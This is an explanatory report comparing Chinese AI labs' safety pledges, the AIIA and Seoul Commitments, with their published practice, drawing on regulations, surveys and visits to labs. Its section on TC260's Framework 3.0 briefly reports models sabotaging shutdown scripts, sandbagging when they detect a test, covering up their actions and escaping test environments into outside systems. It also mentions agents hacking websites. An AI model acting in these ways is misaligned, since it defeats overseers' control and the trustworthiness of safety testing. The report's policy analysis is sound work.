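# The gap between Chinese AI labs' safety commitments and their published safety practice

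## Chinese AI developers, their rules and the meaning of a say-do gap

A say-do gap is the difference between what a company has said it will do and what anyone can show it has done. Many Chinese AI developers have signed pledges to test their models, manage severe risks and be open about both, but reviews in 2025 and 2026 found that few of their model releases came with published safety results. How much this matters depends partly on what Chinese rules already require of these companies. It also depends on what can be inferred from a lack of published results, since a company may run a test without publishing the result.

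### The companies and the vocabulary

Nine companies recur in the evidence. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet groups that had other businesses before they built AI models. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, ByteDance (TikTok's owner) makes Doubao, Tencent makes Hunyuan and Baidu makes Ernie. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun are younger firms that mostly build models. DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025 with its R1 model, Moonshot makes Kimi, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes the GLM series.

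These Chinese developers are serious competitors. According to China Daily's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, R1, Qwen, Kimi and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large helped cut the lead of the best closed models to less than a year in some cases. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks.

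Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory and not a company, also comes up often. In 2025 it worked with Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, on a detailed process for managing risks from the most advanced models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the two also published test results.

Most of these developers release at least some models with open weights, meaning they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. With open weights, outsiders can test a model thoroughly even when its developer has published nothing about safety, but they learn little from those tests about what the developer did before release.

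In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can find faults before users do. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could escape human control. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests; people often call shorter versions model cards. A safety framework states which risks a developer tests for across its models, what level of risk it considers too high and what it will do if a model reaches that level. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the American nonprofit evaluator METR, is a template for such a framework, written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer.

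### What "safety" means in Chinese official use

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so English translations differ. The standards committee behind China's main guidance document on AI risk gave it the English title "AI Safety Governance Framework". The law firm Haynes Boone used "Security" instead in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, and the newsletter ChinAI used "Safety/Security" in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. When a Chinese company promises *anquan* testing, an English reader can't tell from the word alone whether it will test if its model helps with weapons, has weaknesses that hackers could exploit, or produces forbidden political speech.

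Official testing has emphasized the last of these. Writing for the China Media Project in 2025, Alex Colville examined a testing standard that took effect on 1 November that year. The standard calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in every language the service supports, and to refresh it at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 risks. Testers in any country would recognize some of them, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including content that undermines national unity or endangers national security. Colville also asked three Chinese models about Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programs and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's recommended some and gave similar praise.

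Colville argues more broadly that Western researchers have been too quick to see Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety converging. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 had input into the standard, and Colville takes this as a sign that they understood the pledge's language in the same political way. The overlap is suggestive but weak evidence of what the signatories meant, because a company can help write a censorship test and also worry about biological weapons.

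Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, whose work Colville criticizes, agree with much of Colville's diagnosis. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they write that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they don't expect that to change. They disagree with Colville about the newer guidance, in which they see a real attempt to think ahead about weapons and loss of control.

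Later events give them some support. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs a safety benchmark that initially covered content, adversarial attacks and applications when it began in 2024. In February 2026 it added risks from the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments, so the wider benchmark doesn't change what a developer has to pass before a launch.

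### Binding rules and the guidance beside them

Before launching a public AI service, a developer must register it with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in a process called filing. Colville describes the CAC's standards as a requirement for every legally launched model. A company that has completed filing has satisfied the regulator on a set of tests, mainly about content, whether or not it has made anything public.

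The CAC also has binding rules for generative AI services. It has not rushed to add other binding rules since, according to a review of its record in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Legislators did add a clause on AI to the revised Cybersecurity Law. In *AI Safety in China #23*, Concordia AI interpreted the clause as a sign of continued policy attention.

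This may change first for agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In a May 2026 policy, the CAC and two other government bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behavior. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Standard, 2026) reports that a mandatory national standard on agent safety is being drafted.

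The AI Safety Governance Framework, by contrast, is advisory. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has issued a version every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls the framework "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies.

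The advice can become binding. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft map of the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

### What the three versions added

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered loss of control, describing a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. It classed this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changes in the social order. In its table matching risks with countermeasures, the only technical countermeasure for loss of control was emergency management for AI systems in key sectors such as government and critical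 infrastructure.

The drafters covered severe misuse in more detail, warning that AI could greatly lower the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They advised developers to keep sensitive data in those fields out of training sets and to trace what customers use AI systems for.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave loss of control more prominence. TC260 made preventing it a governing principle and made the scenario more specific by adding a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in machine intelligence, according to The Straits Times' (2026) version of the Reuters report. The countermeasures also became more concrete. Sheehan and Singer point to circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a requirement that humans keep the final decision at critical stages.

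The drafters now worried that extremists could misuse a model's ability to retrieve documents to get weapons knowledge. They also discussed open weights, in what Sheehan and Singer consider the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks. They warned that criminals could more easily train malicious models from open ones. They recommended that developers do more to assess how flaws in a base model spread to the systems that others build on it, a weak remedy that Sheehan and Singer also find unsatisfying.

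TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes some of these scenarios as reported incidents. Its preface notes that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will outrun human control. The framework also commits to studying common norms for catastrophic AI risks. Its list of model faults now includes deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing instructions. In the industry cases it cites, some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done. Others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and got into real outside systems.

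The misuse pages of 3.0 focus on cyberattacks. An attacker can now direct a complex operation in ordinary language, and an agent with a legitimate task may start an attack that nobody asked for.

TC260 concludes that such behavior undermines safety testing. A published test result is weaker evidence of a model's safety if the model could detect that it was being tested.

None of the three versions is binding, so none obliges a developer to publish its tests. Version 1.0 advises developers to test regularly and write detailed reports that analyze problems and propose improvements, but it doesn't specify who should see those reports. It also recommends proper disclosure of a system's principles, capacities, uses and safety risks, and advises service providers to publicize what a product can and cannot do. A company could meet these disclosure recommendations by publishing a page of known weaknesses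 without any test figures.

Version 2.0 called for a national system of AI safety assessment. Sheehan and Singer discuss that proposal, and Geopolitechs gives examples from more than 30 new guidelines, such as keeping logs and checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities. Neither account mentions publishing results.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted framework 3.0, gave the clearest statement on it. In an interview carried by the national radio site 央广网, in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li described a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Under this scheme, the findings can go to the company, its contractor and the state without reaching the public. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical center, said that routine professional testing of safety guardrails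 was still missing and urgently needed. Any obligation a Chinese developer has to report publicly on its dangerous-capability tests therefore comes from its own pledges, not from the framework.

### Three gaps

People who say a company has failed to meet its safety commitments may be making any of three comparisons, each of which needs different evidence.

One way to measure the gap is to look for published documents that match the text of a pledge, such as a safety framework, a system card or a test result for a named model. Anyone with internet access and some patience can do this, which is why most of the numbers in the debate come from such searches.

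Comparing a company's promises with its conduct is much harder. It requires knowing whether staff ran the tests, whether they tested the version that the company released, and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. The evidence is held inside the company, and outsiders can get it only through interviews, audits, leaks or a regulator's files.

One can also compare publication with conduct by asking whether a company's documents truthfully describe what it did. A system card might report tests of an earlier version of the model, or managers might ignore the stopping rule in their own safety framework. Outside testing can catch some of these discrepancies. If a card reports that a model refuses questions about nerve agents but independent testers easily get answers, there is a problem with the card, the company's tests or the version it released.

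A company can keep a safety commitment without publishing evidence that it did. For example, an invented company called Northlake signs a pledge to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. Its staff put 400 questions to the next model and get useful answers to 30 of them. They retrain the model, test it again, get useful answers to two, and decide that this is low enough. Northlake then releases the weights with a page of mathematics and coding scores that does not mention biology.

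Northlake did what it had pledged to do but published nothing about it. A reviewer who checks the pledge against Northlake's documents will find no evidence that it was kept and record a failure, although the only gap is between what Northlake promised and what it published.

If Northlake also promised to publish the results, it has broken its word by staying silent, however careful its staff were. The exact wording of a pledge therefore matters, because silence is strong evidence that a company has broken a promise to publish but much weaker evidence that it has broken a promise to test.

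If Northlake had skipped the second round of testing and published a neat system card with an invented figure of two in 400, the same reviewer would have given it full marks.

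## What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese developers have promised to do a lot of safety work internally but have promised much less about publishing it. Their main pledge is the AIIA Commitments, which 17 companies signed in December 2024. CAICT drafted the text and released it through China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the industry ministry. Three Chinese companies have also signed the Seoul Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024. Those commitments have stricter requirements for publishing.

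### The six AIIA Commitments

The pledge came out in Chinese and English. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the English text in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

| Commitment | What signatories promise | What an outsider could check | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Teams and risk management | Name a leader for AI safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic safety risk baselines", take "appropriate" measures when releasing open models, and manage risk from development through deployment | Whether the company names the leader or describes the team and baselines, which it has not promised to do | Having no such leader, team or baselines |
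| II. Testing | Have red-teaming experts test each model before release or update. For large models, give priority to reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Very little, unless the company publishes results or opens its records | Releasing or updating a model without testing it first |
| III. Data | Detect and deal with poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and stop models from leaking it | Published data policies, known leaks, and attempts by researchers to extract private data | Leaving user data unencrypted or open to unauthorized staff |
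| IV. Infrastructure | Run regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), report weaknesses and keep an incident response plan | Exposed servers, and how the company reacts when someone reports one | Having no regular tests or no response plan |
| V. Transparency | Disclose safety governance measures, describe what a model can and cannot do, and tell the public about potential risks | The company's model documentation, website and service agreements | Releasing a model with no public account of its limits or risks |
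| VI. Frontier research | Assess risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and share findings with the public | Published safety research | Doing no such research, or keeping all the findings private |

The first four commitments are about internal work. In Commitment II, developers promise to test their models but don't mention results, so failing to publish any doesn't by itself show a breach. A former employee might reveal a breach, or a model might have a fault so easy to find that no competent red team could have missed it. Even such a fault wouldn't prove a breach, because the red team may have found it and managers may have released the model anyway, which Commitment II does not forbid.

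A developer's failure to publish matters most under Commitment V, but its standard is low. Signatories may inform the public "through model documentation, service agreements, or others", so a paragraph in the terms of service warning that the model makes mistakes would arguably meet the requirement to disclose risks. "Governance measures" could mean a full safety framework or a web page about a safety committee.

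Commitment VI provides the best textual argument that signatories are obliged to publish some test results. A company that tests a new agent for uncontrollable behavior has assessed a frontier risk, and it promised to share such findings. The argument works only if a routine pre-release test counts as research, which a company's lawyers would presumably deny.

The Chinese wording is a little firmer than the English on disclosure and a little looser on risk, which matters when judging whether a company has kept its promises. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), published on the news site IT Home, gives the July 2025 reissue in both languages. Under Commitment V, the Chinese text has signatories "publicly disclose" a model's functions, fields of use and limitations, while the English has them only "provide clear information". Under Commitment I, the Chinese text calls for risk baselines that fit "practical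 needs", while the English calls for "realistic" ones.

Some accounts make the pledge sound stricter than it is. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the signatories as promising continuous testing that includes "alignment checks" (checks that a model pursues the goals its developers intended). That phrase appears in neither AGORA's English text nor the Chinese text of the reissue.

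### Where the Seoul Commitments go further

Four duties in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) have only weak counterparts in the AIIA Commitments.

| Seoul duty | What an outsider could check | What would break it | Nearest AIIA wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France (preamble) | Whether the document exists, when it appeared and what it covers | Publishing no framework by the deadline | Disclose "safety and security governance measures", with no set document or date |
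| Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain the choice, give specific examples and monitor how close models come (II) | Whether the framework has thresholds, reasons and examples | Setting no thresholds, or ones so vague that nobody could tell when a model had crossed them | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Set out what happens at a threshold, and do not develop or deploy a model at all if nothing can keep its risks below it (IV) | Whether the framework has such a procedure. Checking that staff follow it requires internal results | Releasing a model that the company itself judges to be over the threshold | Outline "processes and measures for risk identification and mitigation", with no duty to stop |
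| Be open with the public about how the company carries out its commitments (VII) | Published reports on tests and decisions | Staying silent without a valid exception | Disclose governance measures and inform the public of potential risks |

The largest difference is that only the Seoul Commitments include a duty to stop. Suppose a company that signed only the AIIA Commitments tests a model and finds that it gives useful help with a nerve agent. The company could still release the model without breaking Commitment II. It might break Commitment I, depending on what counts as an "appropriate" safety measure for an open model, which the text doesn't define. Under the Seoul Commitments, the company should already have decided how much help is too much, and it should hold the model back if it can't reduce the risk.

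A "risk baseline" could serve as a threshold if a company wrote it that way, but the AIIA text does not require companies to explain where the baseline lies, give examples or act when a model fails to meet it. It also includes no role for outside evaluators, while Seoul signatories promise to conduct internal and external red-teaming and to explain how far outsiders take part in assessing risks.

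The Seoul Commitments also have loopholes. A signatory may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It should then share the details with trusted parties such as its home government, so a Chinese company could meet this part of the pledge by reporting to the Chinese government. Each signatory also decides for itself whether the remaining risk is below the threshold.

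The Seoul text's definition of "frontier AI" may be its largest loophole. It covers only general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A developer some months behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualifies, though its decision to sign would weaken that argument. The AIIA Commitments apply to AI models in general, and to updates as well as first releases. They also include a line on open models, which the Seoul text lacks, and cover training data and infrastructure in more detail.

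### Who signed, and when

The AIIA list uses legal names, so some familiar companies are hard to recognize. DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest, MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu and Z.ai as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang. ByteDance signed through its subsidiary Volcano Engine. These four, along with Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, are seven of the nine developers that recur in the evidence. The other two, Moonshot and StepFun, are not on the list. The remaining ten signatories include Huawei, SenseTime, Ant Group, the state-owned China Mobile and 01.AI, a model developer that the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded.

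Sources differ on how many Chinese companies signed the Seoul Commitments because the list of signatories grew. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) names only Zhipu, which was correct when it appeared on 28 January 2025. The UK government added more organizations ten days later, according to the update history of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The news service MLex (2025) identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the American company Magic AI. Zhang and colleagues, writing later, therefore count three Chinese companies among 20 signatories.

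MiniMax and 01.AI joined on the Friday before the Paris summit, which began on Monday and was the deadline for publishing a safety framework. The original text gives late signers no extra time. Holding the two companies to a one-weekend deadline would be harsh, but they were still obliged to publish after the summit. Zhang and colleagues found that neither they nor Z.ai had published a framework, while the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit, credited Z.ai with one.

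The larger Chinese developers did not sign. According to Singer, the organizers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, so at least some had the chance to join. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still listed DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as not having signed.

Whether a company breaks a promise by publishing nothing about safety therefore depends on which pledges it signed. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have signed both and have promised the public a safety framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu have signed only the AIIA Commitments, so they have promised the public much less. Moonshot and StepFun have signed neither. If Moonshot releases a model without saying anything about safety, people may reasonably criticize the release, but it can't breach either pledge.

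### The reissue of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and three other institutions released an updated version of the commitments, named the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Despite its name, it is a list of promises, not a safety framework of the kind the Seoul signatories agreed to publish. The host was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose Chinese name contains the word for "network".

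CnAISDA's Chinese name is more accurate than its English one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. It began in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Unlike them, it doesn't seem to be set up to test models. Its main job is to represent China abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found its tie to the government unclear, but a month after their paper, an official of China's main planning agency publicly confirmed that institutions had founded it with government support.

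CnAISDA has little means of checking whether companies keep their promises. AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. Its founding document mentions early warning thresholds for AI that may pose catastrophic risks, but the company commitments it released five months later contain none.

The promises changed little. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference found the first five commitments unchanged. Commitment VI now includes assessing how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and preventing abuse in "high-risk scenarios", but it defines neither term. It no longer mentions agents, robots or "uncontrollable elements", the December text's closest reference to loss of control. A new Commitment VII covers international exchange and public education.

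The English preamble describes self-discipline as a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community", while the Chinese text in 汪's report has only "society's trust", a difference that hints at the intended audience.

There is little evidence that companies signed this second round of commitments, although AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from it. The published text lists no companies and names the members of CnAISDA, which are research institutions, as having launched it. Concordia AI describes a new website with five additional signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joining the original 17. Six months later, CAICT (中国信通院) gave the same total in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which counts 22 signatories to the December 2024 pledge.

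The 17 original signatories and five newcomers add up to 22, so DeepSeek has probably stayed on the list. But Zhang and colleagues write that the five newcomers signed the updated version, so an original signatory could have declined it. Even if DeepSeek declined, it would have avoided only the new lines on abuse and international exchange. Its December 2024 promises to test before release and to disclose limits and risks would still stand.

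Alongside the reissue, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices in July 2025, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) report. The disclosures covered topics such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. They partly meet Commitment V, but Concordia AI judged them brief and fairly generic, with little detail on what any one company does.

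CAICT also said it would follow up with the signatories through disclosure, testing and verification, in an announcement that the cybersecurity site Secrss (2025) reposted. By CAICT's own account, 18 companies had described their practices by January 2026, but it still described such tests as something the industry could do in future, partly to confirm that companies' disclosures are true.

### The pledge on AI agents

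In early February 2026, about six months after agents disappeared from Commitment VI, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents under AIIA's leadership, according to Concordia AI. Its brief mention gives neither the companies' names nor the terms. The companies may have signed at the alliance's plenary meeting in Beijing on 3 February, which SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) describes, but the matching dates are the only evidence for this. Without the names and terms, nobody can use the agent commitments to grade a particular developer.

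In July 2026 Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies signed a pact on how agents collect and use personal data, as TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports. It is easy to confuse with the earlier agreement, but it concerns privacy and came from a different body, the China Internet Association.

### Convergence with Seoul, or political control

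Scott Singer and Alex Colville read the December 2024 pledge in nearly opposite ways. Singer sees it as a sign that Chinese companies are converging with Western ones. The pledge and the Seoul commitments both promise red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for managing risk, sometimes in identical words. Singer infers that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, and thinks this fits a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. In November 2023, for example, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk, two weeks after announcing its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

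Singer also expects the pledge to be influential because the AIIA is behind it. An earlier AIIA pledge and its related recommendations, from 2019 and 2020, became a foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer acknowledges that the Chinese text lacks the red lines central to the Seoul Commitments, and suggests that they may have seemed too restrictive to a government eager for economic growth.

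Colville, writing for the China Media Project, argues that this similarity of language is misleading. The AIIA text doesn't define red-teaming, but the testing standard Colville examined defines it as asking a model questions from the standard's question bank to see whether the answers are "safe". A key body in drafting the standard helped write a set of sample questions that illustrates what "safe" can mean. The set classifies advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization as undermining national unity. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so Colville reasons that the signatories knew of it when they promised to red-team their models.

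That argument about timing also supports Singer's position. Zhang and colleagues point out that the February 2024 draft directed developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. If the signatories had the draft in mind, they had that passage in mind too. However, the final standard didn't make the passage a testing requirement, so a developer can pass the official tests without checking its models for any of these abilities.

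The wording of the pledge gives neither reading much support. It contains nothing about socialist values, national unity or forbidden content, and nothing about weapons, cyberattacks or catastrophe. Singer writes that both pledges promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but only the Seoul text has the words "severe and novel threats". The AIIA signatories promised to give priority to general reasoning and to performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance. Commitment II, judged by its wording alone, is mostly a promise that the product will work reliably for business customers.

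CAICT's later writing is better evidence of what the drafters meant, and it supports Colville on testing. The CAICT report divides the industry's safety tests by purpose. It lists AIIA's own benchmark under content safety and the work of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI under tests of dangerous capabilities. It cites Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property as an example of how companies should set their bottom lines, and OpenAI as an example of setting limits on frontier risk.

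But the same report discusses models that sabotage their own shutdown or behave better when they detect a test, so the drafters plainly know about these dangers. Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, warned at the July 2025 session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, according to Concordia AI. Yu may well have counted this among the "high-risk scenarios" in the new Commitment VI. If so, it is odd that the drafters didn't name it in the text, since that would have bound the companies to something definite.

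Singer is probably right about where the pledge came from, and Colville is probably right about which testing signatories are most certain to have done. A developer that ran only the regulator's question bank before a launch could argue that it had red-teamed the model, as Commitment II requires, but it would still have to explain why it hadn't tested reasoning or performance in fields like healthcare. A Seoul signatory that did the same with a frontier model would have broken its promise to look for severe threats.

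## What surveys and interviews report about Chinese scientists, students and lab staff

No published survey seems to have sampled the staff of Chinese AI labs, so nobody can say what share of the people who build Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek's models worry about severe risks. The available evidence covers students, academics in international surveys, senior scientists who speak in public, and the few lab employees whom foreign visitors have met. Many of these people are concerned about AI in some form, but few have any say over when a company releases a model.

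### Students and the Chinese public

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They recruited respondents over three days in April 2024 through online platforms open only to current students, and paid each up to 20 yuan (about $2.80).

| Statement or question, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or unsure |
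|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% | 14% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 19% |
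| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Many more students supported regulating AI than pausing it. But Corvino and Li didn't ask about regulating anything else, so it's hard to know whether 85% support is high for Chinese students. They also warn that, when asked about regulation and cooperation with the United States, some students may have given the answer they thought the government wanted. The survey was anonymous, but students had to provide a WeChat ID to get paid.

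The answers about extinction are harder to interpret. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk got the second most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Corvino and Li also give the wording of the question on threats to the human race as "how worried are you", but report the answers as agreement that the threat is possible, which a student could easily believe without being worried.

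The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organization run by the scientist Yi Zeng, had also asked a Chinese sample about a pause. Corvino and Li report that 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. But 90.81% wanted an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. Some of that difference must come from the wording, because a pause has obvious drawbacks, while a framework with no stated contents gives people nothing to object to. None of these questions was about whether developers should publish their safety tests.

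These results are also old. The students answered nine months before DeepSeek released R1 and well before Chinese companies began selling agents. A newer survey by University College London covers the Chinese public, not scientists. SCMP's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) describes the public's attitudes as strikingly positive.

### Researchers in international surveys

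Several international studies include some researchers from China or elsewhere in Asia. The oldest, *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), is mainly about where AI researchers want to live. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for forecasts, including the chance that AI causes human extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked about risks, benefits and responsibilities.

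Two other recent studies are smaller. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on long interviews about AI systems that do AI research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts gives its judgments over several rounds.

| Study | When people answered | Who answered | What it can show about China |
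|---|---|---|---|
| *Skilled and Mobile* | September–October 2019 | 524 authors of papers at leading AI conferences | 21 lived in China |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading conferences and journals | Groups people by where they took their first degree, with Asia as one region |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 8% of those who named a country worked in China, or about 300 people |
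| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers | Counts only five companies as "frontier", none of them Chinese |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Published June 2026 | 272 experts on AI risk | 17 were from Asia. Nine worked at frontier AI companies, in any country |

In the 2023 forecasts, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, than other respondents did, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher. The median for the whole sample was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. Respondents from Asia were also less likely to answer the survey, so the overall figure may be slightly too low. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and South Korea, and someone who studied in Beijing may now work in California, so the result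 is only weak evidence against the view that Chinese researchers are unusually relaxed about AI.

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers which one thing worried them most, only 3.4% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. This is compatible with the previous result, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues ran the survey only in English and published no separate results for China. Of the whole sample, 77% worked in universities or research organizations.

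AI Impacts also criticizes the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own survey. The 7.6% that O'Donovan and colleagues report is the share of invited people who started the survey. They analyzed answers from about 4% of those invited.

None of these studies reports results for people who work at Chinese AI companies. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire for its safety index, but its questions cover company practice, not what employees think.

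### What visitors to the labs heard

In late April and early May 2026, a group of mostly American and British writers and AI specialists spent about nine days visiting Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, described the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Other accounts include China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published in the China Media Project's newsletter; Kevin Xu's in Interconnected (2026); and White's *Eight Days in China*. When these accounts agree, it may just be because they are based on the same conversations.

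Technicians at Moonshot told the group that AI safety research was "overrated". According to China Chatbot, they saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence because the company had too little computing power for those dangers to arise. One was more concerned about jobs than about existential risk. The computing power argument is at least coherent for superintelligence, but it does not apply to a less capable model that could help someone break into a hospital's network.

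During another lab visit, a developer who trained agents said the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking websites. China Chatbot does not identify the developer's company. The team had written its own internal safety framework and borrowed from METR's work. Technicians had been working on such problems for months before China's internet regulator issued its policy on agents in May.

If the developer's account is right, at least one Chinese company, like the invented Northlake, has done safety work that a search of published documents would miss. It is unclear how much, because an "internal safety framework" could include thresholds and a rule for stopping a release, or could be a few pages of engineering advice.

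Lambert's impression was that far fewer Chinese than American researchers had developed opinions on the long-term social risks of their models or wanted to influence those risks, and that the Chinese researchers saw their job as building the best model. Lambert first attributed this to humility, then corrected the post to say that these researchers had grown up in a system that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. Some may also have had opinions but been too cautious to share them with a foreign blogger they had just met.

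A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied to the post and agreed with Lambert that an engineering mindset often crowds out thinking about society and morality. The reader added that Lambert had probably missed the rivalry between labs because people did not want to show it to a visitor. This possibility is a good reason not to rely on any impression from such a trip.

China Chatbot acknowledges that the group met only a few people at each company, all of them trying to make a good impression. The Beijing News quoted one of them as saying that the visit was a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad.

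Nathan Labenz, who hosts the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, made a separate two-week trip in July 2026. The podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* names none of the people or companies he visited. At one large technology company, senior leaders, including the general counsel and the head of AI security, insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, such as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. They also said that an AI agent sent them a daily report on the American AI safety debate.

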